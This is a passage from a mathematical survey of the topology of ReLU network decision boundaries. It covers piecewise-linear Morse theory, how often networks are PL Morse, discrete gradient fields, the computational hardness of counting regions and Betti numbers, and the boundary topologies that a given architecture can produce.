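In a generic, supertransversal network with n inputs, n bent hyperplanes cross at each vertex, so the vertex has 2n edges in n opposite pairs. Brooks and Masden (2024), in *Combinatorial Regularity for Relatively Perfect Discrete Morse Gradient Vector Fields*, describe a test for whether a vertex is critical that uses only these edges, and credit it to Grigsby and colleagues and to Masden's thesis. If the output F is not constant on any of the edges, the vertex is critical if and only if, for every pair, F increases along both edges away from the vertex or decreases along both. The index is the number of pairs along which F decreases.

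The test works because the pairs contribute to F independently. Each region around a vertex v is, near v, a cone spanned by one edge from each pair, and F is affine on it. Moving distances t₁, …, tₙ along these edges leads to a point where

F = F(v) + s₁t₁ + … + sₙtₙ,

where sᵢ is the slope of F along the i-th edge. A pair of rising edges therefore contributes a term like |xᵢ|, and a pair of falling edges a term like −|xᵢ|, as in the definition of a nondegenerate critical point. If one edge of a pair rises and the other falls, F keeps increasing along the path through v, so it can serve as a coordinate there and v is regular.

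For the running example, the test gives:

| Vertex | f | Along one line | Along the other line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | y = 0: rises both ways | x + y = 1: rises both ways | Critical, index 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | x = 0: rises both ways | x + y = 1: falls towards (1, 0), rises the other way | Regular |
| (0, 0) | 3 | x = 0: falls towards (0, 1), rises the other way | y = 0: falls towards (1, 0), rises the other way | Regular |

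The topology therefore changes only at c = 1, where a new component appears. The vertex (0, 1) shows why every pair must be checked. The function rises in both directions along one pair, but it falls in only one direction along the other, so the topology doesn't change there.

No such simple test exists for piecewise linear functions in general. Grunert and colleagues show that in high dimensions some of the questions involved are undecidable: no algorithm can answer them in every case. General piecewise linear functions can also have degenerate vertices that survive small perturbations. One example is the monkey saddle, where three falling directions alternate with three rising ones. A slight tilt splits a smooth monkey saddle into two ordinary saddles, but a piecewise linear one can persist. A generic, supertransversal network with two inputs cannot have a monkey saddle at a vertex with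 no flat edges, because only four edges meet there and a monkey saddle requires six alternating directions.

### A saddle that joins two curves

The running example has no saddle, but the following function does:

g(x, y) = |x − 1| + |x + 1| − |x| + |y|.

A hidden layer of eight neurons can compute it, with two neurons for each absolute value. The two neurons in each pair change between active and inactive along the same line, so the network is not generic. But near each vertex the lines still cross like coordinate axes, so the test applies. The vertices are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), with values 1, 2 and 1. The function rises along all four edges at the two outer vertices, so they have index 0. At the origin it falls in both directions along y = 0 and rises in both directions along x = 0, so the index is 1.

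For thresholds between 1 and 2, the boundary consists of two diamonds, one around each outer vertex. They touch at the origin when the threshold reaches 2, and above 2 they form a single closed curve. The boundary's β0 therefore goes from 0 to 2 and then to 1.

We can also use the indices to check the count. Attaching a k-dimensional cell changes the Euler characteristic by (−1)^k, so if the sublevel set starts out empty, its Euler characteristic at a later threshold is the number of even-index critical vertices passed so far minus the number of odd-index ones. For g, this gives 2 between the thresholds 1 and 2, and 2 − 1 = 1 above 2, which matches two filled diamonds and then one filled polygon.

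The boundary's Betti numbers can stay the same when the topology of the decision regions changes. The function |x| − |y| has a saddle at the origin. Its boundary consists of two V-shaped curves, one above the other at threshold −1 and side by side at threshold 1, so the boundary's Betti numbers are the same at both thresholds. But the inputs below the threshold form two separate pieces at −1 and one at 1, while the inputs above it form one piece at −1 and two at 1.

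### How often a network is PL Morse

The vertex test assumes that F is not constant on any edge, but flat cells larger than a vertex are common in ReLU networks. In a network with one hidden layer, they occur for almost all weights only if the layer has a region where all its neurons are off. For n inputs and n₁ hidden neurons, Grigsby and colleagues derive

P(PL Morse) = [C(n₁, n + 1) + C(n₁, n + 2) + … + C(n₁, n₁)] / 2^(n₁),

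where C(n₁, k) is the binomial coefficient "n₁ choose k".

The derivation counts the ways to choose the on side of each hyperplane. Reversing the signs of a neuron's weights and bias swaps its on and off sides without moving its hyperplane. The formula assumes that all 2^(n₁) choices are equally likely, as they are for random weights and biases with distributions symmetric about zero. Each region has every neuron off under exactly one choice, and this choice is different for each region. The number of choices that leave some region with every neuron off is therefore the number of regions, C(n₁, 0) + … + C(n₁, n). Subtracting this from 2^(n₁) gives the numerator above.

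With two inputs and three neurons, there are eight choices of orientation and seven regions, so the probability that no region has every neuron off is 1/8. The running example uses the one choice with this property. Reversing all three neurons would switch them all off inside the triangle and make the output constant there.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Probability of being PL Morse |
|---|---|---|
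| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.999 |

The probability is 0 if the layer has no more neurons than its n inputs, exactly 1/2 if it has 2n + 1 neurons, and close to 1 if it is much wider. In deeper networks, the formula with n₁ as the width of the first layer gives only an upper bound, because a region where the whole first layer is off stays flat regardless of the later layers, and later layers can create more flat regions. So for a network that takes 28 by 28 pixel images, the probability is 0 unless the first layer has more than 784 neurons.

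Brooks and Masden write that most ReLU networks are PL Morse, while Grigsby and colleagues write that most are not. The formula shows that neither statement holds for all architectures. Most networks with a single hidden layer are PL Morse if the layer has more than 2n + 1 neurons, and most are not if it has fewer. The result by Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden concerns random weights, but training can change how often flat regions occur.

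For random symmetric weights, Grigsby and colleagues give a lower bound of 2^(−w) on the probability that a given input lies in a flat region, where w is the width of the last hidden layer. Each neuron is equally likely to be on or off at that input, so all w are off with probability 2^(−w). The same argument applies to every hidden layer, and the signs in different layers are independent. In a network with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, at least one layer is entirely off at a given input with probability 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27%. With a single layer of 50 neurons, the probability is 2^(−50), less than one in a trillion. This supports Grigsby and colleagues' expectation that PL Morse networks become rarer with depth.

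*Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs* (2024) proves that a network covered by smooth Morse theory has no critical points if its layer widths decrease monotonically. By contrast, a ReLU network whose first layer is no wider than its input almost always has a whole region of degenerate points, because a ReLU has slope zero whenever it is off.

### What larger flat cells do

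If F is constant on a full-dimensional cell, every point of that cell is degenerate, because the level set through the point contains a full-dimensional piece. Near a regular or nondegenerate critical point, the level set has lower dimension than the input space. Grigsby and colleagues show that, for almost all networks with one hidden layer, all degenerate points lie in a single cell, the region where every neuron is off.

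To measure the effect of flat cells on topology, Grigsby and colleagues take the flat cells with a given value a and consider one connected component K of their union. They compare the sublevel set F ≤ a with the same set after removing K. The local homological complexity of K is the total rank, over all dimensions, of the relative homology groups

H_i(F ≤ a, (F ≤ a) ∖ K).

This rank is the number of independent components, loops and higher-dimensional holes that adding K creates or destroys. It is 0 for a regular vertex and 1 for a nondegenerate critical vertex. The global complexity of the network is the sum of these ranks over all such components K and all values a. It is 1 for the running example and 3 for g, which has two minima and a saddle.

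A large flat cell may have no effect on topology. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) is zero on the quarter-plane where x and y are both at most 0. At any threshold just below or just above 0, the boundary is a single unbounded curve, and the sublevel set stays in one piece throughout. The quarter-plane therefore has complexity 0, although the network is not PL Morse. A flat cell can also act as an ordinary minimum. The earlier function ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(1 − x − y) − 1 is zero on a triangle and positive elsewhere. Its sublevel set changes from empty to one component as the threshold passes 0, so the triangle has complexity 1.

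A flat cell can have arbitrarily high complexity, even in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer. Grigsby and colleagues prove this with an even number of lines tangent to the unit circle at equally spaced points. Each line bounds the region where one neuron is on, which is the side away from the circle, and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1 around the circle. With six lines, all neurons are off inside a hexagon, so the output there is 0, and the output just across its sides alternates between negative and positive. At a threshold slightly below 0, the sublevel set near the hexagon has three separate pieces. Slightly above 0, the hexagon joins them into one, which removes two components, so the complexity is 2. The hexagon acts like a monkey saddle spread over a flat region. With 2k + 2 lines, the same construction gives complexity k.

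### Discrete gradient fields

Once a program knows which vertices are critical, it may be able to discard most of the other cells before computing homology. Robin Forman's discrete Morse theory provides a way to do this by pairing cells with their facets, with no cell in more than one pair. The pairs define paths that go from a facet up to its partner, then down to a different facet of that partner, and so on. *Persistence-Augmented Neural Networks* (2026) describes these paths as the discrete counterpart of curves that follow a smooth vector field. If no path returns to its start, the pairing is a discrete gradient field, and the unpaired cells are called critical. The homotopy type depends on how the critical cells are attached as well as on their number and dimensions, and the whole gradient field contains enough information to determine it.

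In a December 2024 paper, Brooks and Masden construct such a pairing for ReLU networks. It leaves exactly one unpaired k-dimensional cell for each critical vertex of index k, apart from an extra point at infinity. Ulderico Fugacci, Claudia Landi and Hanife Varlı had done this for simplicial complexes, but only up to dimension three. The construction for ReLU networks works for any number of inputs because the cells around every vertex have the same simple arrangement.

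The construction assigns each cell to the vertex where F reaches its maximum on that cell. In the running example, f has no maximum on the unbounded edges and regions, so only the triangle, its sides and its corners are assigned. The vertex (1, 0) has no other cells assigned to it. The vertex (0, 1) has the side that leads down to (1, 0), and (0, 0) has the other two sides and the triangle.

At a regular vertex, the program chooses an edge that falls while its opposite edge rises. It then pairs cells whose sign sequences differ only in the sign that distinguishes this edge from the vertex. At (0, 0), the side towards (1, 0) is a suitable choice, and it differs from the vertex in the sign of x. The pairs for the whole example are:

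| Vertex | Lower cell | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, +), the vertex | (+, 0, +), the side towards (1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0, +, +), the side towards (0, 1) | (+, +, +), the triangle |
| (0, 1) | (0, +, 0), the vertex | (+, +, 0), the side towards (1, 0) |

The signs are those of x, y and 1 − x − y. Of the seven cells, only the vertex (1, 0) is unpaired, and it is the critical vertex of index 0. Paths from the other two vertices lead down to it.

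At a critical vertex of index k, a similar procedure leaves one k-dimensional cell unpaired. The saddle of g is an example, after a small tilt such as 0.1x is added to give the two minima different values. The function decreases along two edges from the origin, one towards each minimum. The program pairs the origin with one of these edges and leaves the other unpaired. The critical cells are then the two minima and the unpaired edge, which represents the bridge between the two diamonds.

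The construction requires a generic, supertransversal network that has a different value at every vertex and no flat cells larger than a vertex, so it excludes every network with a region where an entire layer is off. It also covers only cells on which F is bounded above. Brooks and Masden consider this restriction minor, because the homotopy type of the sublevel set changes only at the values of vertices.

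A program can find the partner of a single cell without computing the whole complex. It uses linear programming to find the vertex where F is highest on the cell, then determines the sign of F's slope along each of the 2n edges at that vertex. When the network has few inputs, finding each sign takes about as much computation as evaluating the network at one point.

Brooks and Masden hope that these local calculations will speed up computing the topology of decision regions. Fewer cells would mean smaller boundary matrices, and following the gradient could locate critical cells without searching every region. They have not yet shown either benefit in practice, and they leave the implementation, the experiments and the extension to flat cells to future work. Local tests also do not show how many critical vertices have yet to be found, and Masden notes that the number of vertices to check grows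 exponentially with the number of inputs.

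## Why exact computation stops at low input dimension

Exact methods face two separate obstacles as the number of inputs grows. First, the number of cells soon exceeds what any program can list. A better representation could in principle avoid listing them. For example, the boundary |x₁| + … + |x_d| = 1 has 2^d flat pieces, but we can tell from the formula alone that it is topologically a sphere. Second, no fast exact method can work for every network unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false.

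### How fast the regions multiply

For one hidden layer of N neurons in general position and d inputs, the binomial sum from the first section gives the exact number of regions. When N is much larger than d, this number is close to N^d / d!. It grows polynomially in N, with degree d, so doubling N multiplies the number of regions by about 2^d.

Depth could make the growth much worse. With L hidden layers of n neurons each, the upper limit on the number of regions is of order n^(Ld). Typical networks stay far below it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that for random weights and biases, a sufficiently large cube contains on average at most

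(TN)^d / d!

regions per unit of volume, provided that N is at least d. Here N counts the neurons in all layers. The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how tightly their biases cluster, but depth does not appear in the formula.

With one input, a region ends where some neuron's value before its ReLU crosses zero. A neuron can create many borders only if its value crosses zero many times, which requires very steep slopes or a precise match between slopes and bias. Random weights rarely produce either, so each neuron adds only a few borders per unit of length. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the average number of regions along any line in an untrained network grows linearly with the number of neurons. With d inputs, the same density in every direction makes the number of regions grow as the number of neurons to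 the power d.

Training could in principle change T, but in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments the number of regions rose by only a small constant factor during training. They trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons to memorize random labels for random points, a task that favors having many regions. For these 96 neurons, the formula N²/2 predicts 4,608 regions.

Gaines and Bi ran complete searches in higher dimensions. The table compares their averages for trained networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons to the exact count for a single layer of 64 neurons.

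| Inputs | Regions, four layers of 16 | Regions, one layer of 64 | Average facets per region | Estimated diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 2,081 | 3.94 | 81 |
| 3 | 54,900 | 43,745 | 5.91 | 82 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 7.85 | 76 |
| 5 | 5,030,000 | 8,303,633 | 9.80 | 71 |

The last two columns describe the four-layer networks. The deep and shallow networks have similar numbers of regions, as expected from Hanin and Rolnick's argument. For one layer of 64 neurons, the count reaches 83 million with six inputs and 5.1 billion with eight.

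Gaines and Bi stopped their search of an eight-input network that predicts California house prices at eight million regions. The network has a single hidden layer, so the binomial sum gives its total without a search, about 1.53 trillion regions. A program that found eight million regions an hour would need almost 22 years to list them. They also stopped at eight million regions for a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, where they searched only the last part, which has two layers of 64 neurons and takes a ten-dimensional hidden representation as its input. The binomial sum for a single layer of 128 neurons with ten inputs gives about 250 trillion regions.

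A single layer of 100 neurons that takes a 28 by 28 pixel image as input has more inputs than neurons, so for almost all weights it has the maximum of 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* cites a network for such images with only 22 hidden neurons, whose regions took tens of hours to count on a server. The paper gives the count as around 10⁷, which can only be a rough order of magnitude, since 22 neurons have at most 2²², or 4.2 million, activation patterns.

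Tracing only the decision boundary takes about as much work as enumerating all the regions with one fewer input. In a single layer of 64 neurons with five inputs, a 65th neuron would add 679,121 regions, one for each piece of its hyperplane. This equals the total number of regions for 64 neurons with four inputs. If the output neuron behaves like a typical hidden neuron, the decision boundary has a similar number of pieces. This makes a few more networks manageable, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with d.

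### Few neighbours and short paths

The connectivity graph has many nodes, but each has few neighbours, and the distances between nodes are short. Similarly, a d-dimensional cube has 2^d corners, but each has only d neighbours, and no two are more than d steps apart.

The diameter of the connectivity graph is the largest number of facets that a shortest path between two regions has to cross. Gaines and Bi bound it by following a straight line from one region to the other. The line crosses each hyperplane of the first layer at most once, so it passes through at most m₁ + 1 first-layer regions, where m₁ is the number of neurons in that layer. Inside each of these, the second layer's borders are also flat, and the line crosses each of the m₂ borders at most once. Continuing through all L layers gives at most

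(m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1) … (m_L + 1) − 1

crossings, whatever the number of inputs. For four layers of 16 neurons, this limit is 83,520. The estimated diameters in the table are between 71 and 82, and they do not grow with the number of inputs.

Gaines and Bi also state that for almost all weights, regions have at most 2d facets on average. Komei Fukuda and colleagues proved this bound in 1991 for arrangements of flat hyperplanes, which covers networks with one hidden layer. Gaines and Bi extend the bound to deep networks by induction, removing the bent hyperplane of one last-layer neuron at a time.

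Suppose that this bent hyperplane consists of P pieces, and that Q cells of dimension d − 2 separate the pieces from each other. Each piece cuts one region in two, so putting the neuron back adds P regions. It also adds P + Q facets: the pieces themselves, and one more for each of the Q old facets that it cuts in two. Every facet borders two regions, so an average of at most 2d means that there are at most d times as many facets as regions. If this holds before the neuron returns, it still holds afterwards provided that

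P + Q ≤ dP, or equivalently Q ≤ (d − 1)P.

In the running example, the output neuron adds four regions and eight facets, so P = Q = 4 and the condition holds with equality.

The last inequality means that the pieces of the bent hyperplane have at most 2(d − 1) facets on average. Gaines and Bi obtain it by applying the same theorem to the bent hyperplane, one dimension lower. If this step were always valid, it would also apply to the decision boundary, which is the bent hyperplane of the output neuron. The step is valid with two inputs, because the pieces are then segments or half-lines, which have at most two endpoints.

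With three inputs, the step can fail. Take a closed boundary surface with V vertices. Four of its edges meet at each vertex, so it has 2V edges. If its Euler characteristic is χ, it has V + χ faces, and the average number of sides per face is

4V / (V + χ).

If the surface is a sphere (χ = 2), its faces have fewer than four sides on average, where four is 2(d − 1) for d = 3. The average is exactly four for a torus (χ = 0) and more than four for a surface with two handles (χ = −2), such as the surface of a pretzel with two holes.

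The same surface leads to a counterexample for the regions. ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise linear function, so the zero set of a last-layer neuron can be a surface with two handles. If the last hidden layer has many such neurons with slightly different biases, their surfaces are nested, and each region between two neighbouring surfaces is a prism. A prism has a top, a bottom and one more facet for each side of its base. The bases have more than 4 sides on average, so the prisms have more than 4 + 2 = 6 facets on average. With enough surfaces, the prisms outnumber all other regions, and the average for the whole network exceeds 2d = 6. This arrangement persists under small changes to the weights, so it is not one of the measure-zero exceptions that the theorem allows.

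The bound of 2d is therefore correct for two inputs and for one hidden layer, but not for all deep networks. The prisms in this example exceed it only slightly, with an average of 6 + 8/(V − 2) facets. All the averages in the table are below 2d, so in practice there are usually fewer than d links to store per region on average. The computation becomes infeasible because of the number of regions.

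### Questions that stay hard without a list of cells

Complexity theory addresses the second obstacle by comparing problems. A central one is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a formula's true-or-false variables can be assigned values that make every clause true. A clause is a condition such as "x₁ or not x₂". A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for SAT and for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm.

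It is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network has a positive output anywhere, that is, whether one of its decision regions is non-empty. Stargalla and colleagues give a construction that makes the reason visible. For a formula with n variables, it uses a network with n inputs and one hidden layer:

F(x) = ε − [δ(x₁) + … + δ(xₙ)] − [sum over all clauses of ReLU(1 − s)], with ε = 1/(n + 1).

δ(x) is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, and four neurons can compute it. For each clause, s adds up x_j for every unnegated variable and 1 − x_j for every negated one. If all inputs are 0 or 1, s is the number of true literals in the clause.

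At a point where all inputs are 0 or 1, every distance is zero. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the clauses subtract nothing and F = ε. If it violates a clause, that clause subtracts 1 and F is negative. If some input is ε or more away from both 0 and 1, the distances subtract at least ε, so F is not positive. All other points lie in small boxes around the 0/1 points. A clause has at most n parts, so if it is violated at the centre of a box, its s is at most nε anywhere in the box. It then subtracts at least 1 − nε = ε, so F is not positive in that box. Therefore, the network has a positive output if and only if the formula has a solution.

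A program that counts the components of a decision region also decides whether the region is empty, so counting components is at least as hard as SAT. It is harder, because each solution of the formula produces exactly one component. In a box around a 0/1 point, F is a constant minus convex functions, so the inputs with F > 0 form a convex set, which is always in one piece. Counting the components therefore counts the formula's solutions, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

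For the formula "x₁ or x₂", the network is

F = 1/3 − δ(x₁) − δ(x₂) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The network built from the formula x₁ ∨ x₂ has nine hidden neurons, and its decision boundary consists of three closed polygons, one around each of the satisfying assignments (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 800 hidden neurons, but no known method can efficiently count the solutions of such formulas in general. For a formula with n variables, each boundary component is topologically an (n−1)-sphere, so β0 and β(n−1) of the boundary both equal the number of solutions, and computing either is #P-hard. The construction doesn't show how hard the Betti numbers between β0 and β(n−1) are to compute, because they are all zero here.

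Deciding whether a decision region is connected is also hard. To show this, we can add a variable y to the formula, add "or y" to every clause, and add the clause "not y or x_j" for each j. The new formula has all the old solutions with y false, and one more in which every variable is true. Its positive region is therefore nonempty, and it is connected if and only if the original formula has no solution. Even the dimension of the boundary is hard to compute, because computing it requires determining whether the boundary is empty.

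These results do not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. If the threshold rises from 0 to ε/2, each solution still has its own component, and sufficiently small changes to the weights neither create nor merge components. However, these are worst-case results, and a trained network may be much easier to analyze than one built from a difficult formula.

### Counting regions is hard too

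Applying one more ReLU to F gives a network with two hidden layers. If the formula has no solution, this network computes the constant 0 and has a single linear region; otherwise, it has at least two. Stargalla and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard and that a positive answer is easy to check, in this case from two activation patterns for which the network computes different affine functions. Wang had already proved NP-hardness for networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs.

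This result holds only if regions are defined solely by the function the network computes. For the activation regions used in the algorithms above, the question is trivial, because any first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight divides the input space in two.

For a network with one hidden layer, a program can quickly decide whether there is more than one linear region, under all six definitions. It groups the neurons that share a hyperplane and checks whether their creases cancel. But computing the exact number of regions is #P-hard even for these networks. The binomial formula applies only to hyperplanes in general position, so it does not cover the hard cases, which use special positions such as hyperplanes x_i = x_j that encode the edges of a graph.

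Approximating the number of regions does not help in general. For networks with three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues construct examples that have one region if a formula has no solution and at least 2ⁿ + 1 regions if it has a solution. Any fast algorithm that could reliably tell these cases apart would solve SAT. Memory is less of a problem than time, because a program can count activation regions by testing all 2^N patterns one after another, storing only the current pattern and a counter.

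### What a fixed input dimension makes possible

If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, the upper limit n^(Ld) is polynomial in the width n. A program can then list all cells in polynomial time. The boundary matrices also have polynomial size, so the program can compute the Betti numbers in polynomial time too. This theoretical result matches the experience that exact methods work for two or three inputs.

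The exponent of n still grows with d. A better algorithm might take 2^d · n² steps, so that d affects only the factor 2^d, not the exponent of n. For n = 1,000 and d = 8, that would be about 256 million steps, compared with 10²⁴ for n^d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, even for deciding whether a network with one hidden layer can produce a positive output. The proof reduces the problem of finding a clique, a group of mutually connected nodes in a graph, to this question. The input dimension grows only in proportion to the size of the clique, so such an algorithm would also find large cliques quickly.

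The lower bounds on running time assume the exponential time hypothesis, which states that SAT with three variables per clause takes exponential time in the number of variables. Under this assumption, listing all regions is essentially the best general method. For a fixed number of layers, the running time of every algorithm has an exponent that grows at least in proportion to the input dimension d.

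Fixing the number of inputs does not by itself make exact computation tractable. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input if the depth is unlimited. Each layer can fold the input line over itself, so the number of linear regions, which are intervals in this case, can double with each layer. Gaines and Bi give an example with L layers of two neurons each and more than 2^L regions.

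Exact computation is still feasible for some networks with many inputs. If a network has only a small number N of neurons, a program can test all 2^N activation patterns with linear programs, and the time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. A narrow first layer also helps, because the output depends on the input only through the first-layer neurons' values. A program can therefore analyse a network with 784 input pixels and five first-layer neurons as a network with five inputs.

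## Which boundary topologies an architecture can produce

An architecture is the list of a network's layer widths, such as (2, 3, 1) for the running example, which has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, so if no choice of weights produces a topology, training cannot produce it on any data. The boundary of a narrow network cannot enclose any set of inputs, however deep the network is. With slightly wider layers, a few dozen neurons can produce a boundary with hundreds of thousands of closed curves, although networks with random weights usually have a boundary in one piece.

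### Layers no wider than the input

If a ReLU network has n ≥ 2 inputs and no hidden layer has more than n neurons, then each decision region is either empty or unbounded, and so is the decision boundary. Three groups proved this independently (Beise, Cruz and Schröder; Hanin and Sellke; Johnson). Grigsby and Lindsey later gave another proof, based on the set of values that the last hidden layer can output. This set has at most one n-dimensional piece. Every point on that piece's border, or on a piece of lower dimension, comes from an unbounded set of inputs. A hyperplane that meets the n-dimensional piece must also meet its border, so a nonempty decision boundary always contains one of these unbounded sets.

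A more direct argument shows that every input has a path to infinity along which F is constant. The first case is a network in which every layer has exactly n neurons and an invertible affine map.

1. If all neurons are on at the starting point, F is affine there. With two or more inputs, there is a direction perpendicular to its slope vector, and F does not change in that direction. Follow it until some neuron reaches zero. If none does, the path is already unbounded.
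2. At a point where some neuron is off or zero, take the earliest layer that contains such a neuron. All neurons in the layers before it are on, so the n values that this layer computes before its ReLUs are an invertible affine function of the input. It is therefore possible to lower this one neuron's value and keep the other n − 1 fixed. The neuron's output stays at zero, so F does not change.
3. If a neuron in an earlier layer reaches zero on the way, repeat step 2 with that layer. The number of layers is finite, so the path eventually continues forever.

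If a layer is narrower than n or its map is not invertible, moving in some direction changes none of the layer's values, and the path can follow that direction instead.

For example, let the first layer compute u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(y), and let the second compute ReLU(u + v − 3) and ReLU(u − v). At (2, 0.5), the second layer outputs 0 and 1.5. Moving diagonally down and to the left lowers u + v and keeps u − v at 1.5, so neither output changes. At (1.5, 0), v reaches zero. From there, the path goes straight down forever, and the outputs stay the same because u and v no longer change.

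The whole path stays in the decision region or boundary that contains its starting point. Every connected component of a decision region or of the boundary is therefore unbounded. With a one-dimensional input, step 1 fails because no perpendicular direction exists. For example, the boundary of ReLU(x) − 1 is the single point x = 1.

The restriction also matters on a bounded domain. Suppose a network with two inputs and at most two neurons per layer approximates |x| + |y| on the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1. Its output F is constant along some path from the origin to the edge of the diamond. The target is 0 at the origin and 1 on the edge, so the network is wrong by at least 1/2 at one end of the path. One more neuron per layer removes this limit. According to *Implicit Hypersurface Approximation Capacity in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), deep networks with n inputs and width n + 1 can approximate every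 continuous function on a closed, bounded domain.

*Implicit Hypersurface Approximation Capacity in Deep ReLU Networks* also describes a result that both decision regions are connected if the layer widths never increase and never exceed n, the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation is a leaky ReLU. A leaky ReLU is invertible, so a layer can only preserve the topology or drop some directions. Each decision region is therefore topologically a half-space.

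Ordinary ReLUs do not have this property. With u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(y) again, the function

F = ReLU(u − 2v) + ReLU(v − 2u) − 1

comes from two hidden layers of two neurons with invertible matrices. It is positive to the right of the curve x = 1 + 2 ReLU(y) and above the curve y = 1 + 2 ReLU(x), and these two areas do not touch. Both are unbounded, as the theorem requires.

### One neuron more than inputs

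A single hidden layer of n + 1 neurons can enclose a set of inputs, as the running example does. Grigsby and Lindsey prove that, at a transversal threshold, each decision region of such a network has at most one bounded component, so the network cannot enclose two separate sets of inputs for the same class.

To see why, consider a bounded component on which F is positive. F has a maximum there, and if it reaches the maximum inside a cell, it is constant on that cell, including the cell's vertices. The component therefore contains a vertex of the complex. Now suppose there are two such components, and take a vertex from each. Each vertex lies on n of the n + 1 hyperplanes, so the two vertices share n − 1 hyperplanes, which meet in a line. Only the two remaining hyperplanes cross this line, so the segment between the vertices is a single edge. F is affine on this edge and positive at both ends,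 so it is positive along the whole edge, and the two components are the same.

More neurons remove this restriction. The function |x − 1| + |x + 1| − |x| + |y| from the section on thresholds uses eight neurons, and its boundary consists of two separate diamonds at any threshold between 1 and 2.

Brooks and Masden completely classify the boundaries of architecture (n, n + 1, 1) for generic networks that are PL Morse, meaning that they have no degenerate points. The n + 1 hyperplanes divide the input space into 2^(n+1) − 1 regions, so exactly one activation pattern is missing. Only one of these regions, a simplex, is bounded. In a PL Morse network, the missing pattern is the one with every neuron off. Every unbounded region has an opposite region with the reverse pattern, so the region with every neuron on, whose reverse pattern is missing, must be the simplex.

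Beyond each corner of the simplex lies an unbounded region where only one neuron is on. Along the edges that lead away from that corner, F rises if the neuron's output weight is positive and falls if it is negative. The signs of the output weights therefore determine the critical vertices:

| Output weights | Critical vertices | Possible boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | One minimum | Empty below its value, a point at it, a sphere above it |
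| All negative | One maximum | A sphere below its value, a point at it, empty above it |
| Mixed | None | One unbounded sheet without holes |

Here "sphere" means an (n − 1)-dimensional sphere, up to homotopy. With two inputs, it is a closed curve. The running example belongs to the first row. Changing its third output weight from 3 to −3 gives

ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(y) − 3 ReLU(1 − x − y),

whose zero set is an open curve. It crosses the triangle from (0.75, 0) to (0, 0.6) and continues from both points as a half-line.

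The classification applies to few networks. By the formula of Grigsby and colleagues, a random network of this shape is PL Morse with probability 1/2^(n+1), or 1 in 8 for two inputs. If the output weights are also equally likely to be positive or negative, all three have the same sign in a quarter of these cases, so 1 random network in 32 is of the same type as the running example or its mirror image. The limit of one bounded component per class also holds for the other networks.

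### How depth multiplies components and holes

Bianchini and Scarselli compared shallow and deep networks with smooth activations by the sum of the Betti numbers of a decision region. For a fixed number of inputs, they found that this sum grows at most polynomially with the number of neurons in a single hidden layer, but can grow exponentially in deep networks. The sum combines the counts of components, loops and cavities, so it does not give the number of each. Ergen and Grillo proved separate bounds on each Betti number for ReLU networks.

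Their lower bounds come from a network that folds its input space. The function

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. It folds the unit interval in half. Applying T twice folds the interval into four, with peaks at 1/4 and 3/4 and zeros at 0, 1/2 and 1. With two inputs, each folding layer needs four neurons, two per input. After two folding layers, sixteen small squares lie on top of one another. Any shape that the remaining layers produce on one of them appears on all sixteen, mirrored where necessary.

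The last hidden layer produces rings. Let X and Y be the inputs after folding, and let s = 1 − X + Y. Four neurons are enough for

F = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1/16) + 2 ReLU(s − 3/16) − ReLU(s − 1/4) + 0.01,

which is negative only when s lies between 0.135 and 0.24. (The constant 0.01 keeps F from being exactly zero on a large area.) The value of s is zero at six points of the unit square, where x is 1/4 or 3/4 and y is 0, 1/2 or 1. Near each of them, s is four times the distance from the point, measured as the horizontal plus the vertical distance. F is therefore negative on a diamond-shaped ring around each point.

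The two points with y = 1/2 have complete rings. The other four lie on the edge of the square, which cuts their rings in half. Inside the square, the region F < 0 therefore has six components and two holes, so β0 = 6 and β1 = 2. The whole network has 12 hidden neurons.

Each further folding layer adds four neurons and doubles the number M of intervals along each axis. There are (M/2)(M/2 − 1) complete rings and M half-rings. The last column of the table gives the maximum number of linear regions for a network with one hidden layer and the same number of neurons. For such a network, the set F < 0 cannot have more components than linear regions, because each linear region contains at most one convex piece of the set.

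| Folding layers | Hidden neurons | M | Holes (β1) | Components (β0) | Limit on β0 for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 37 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 79 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 137 |
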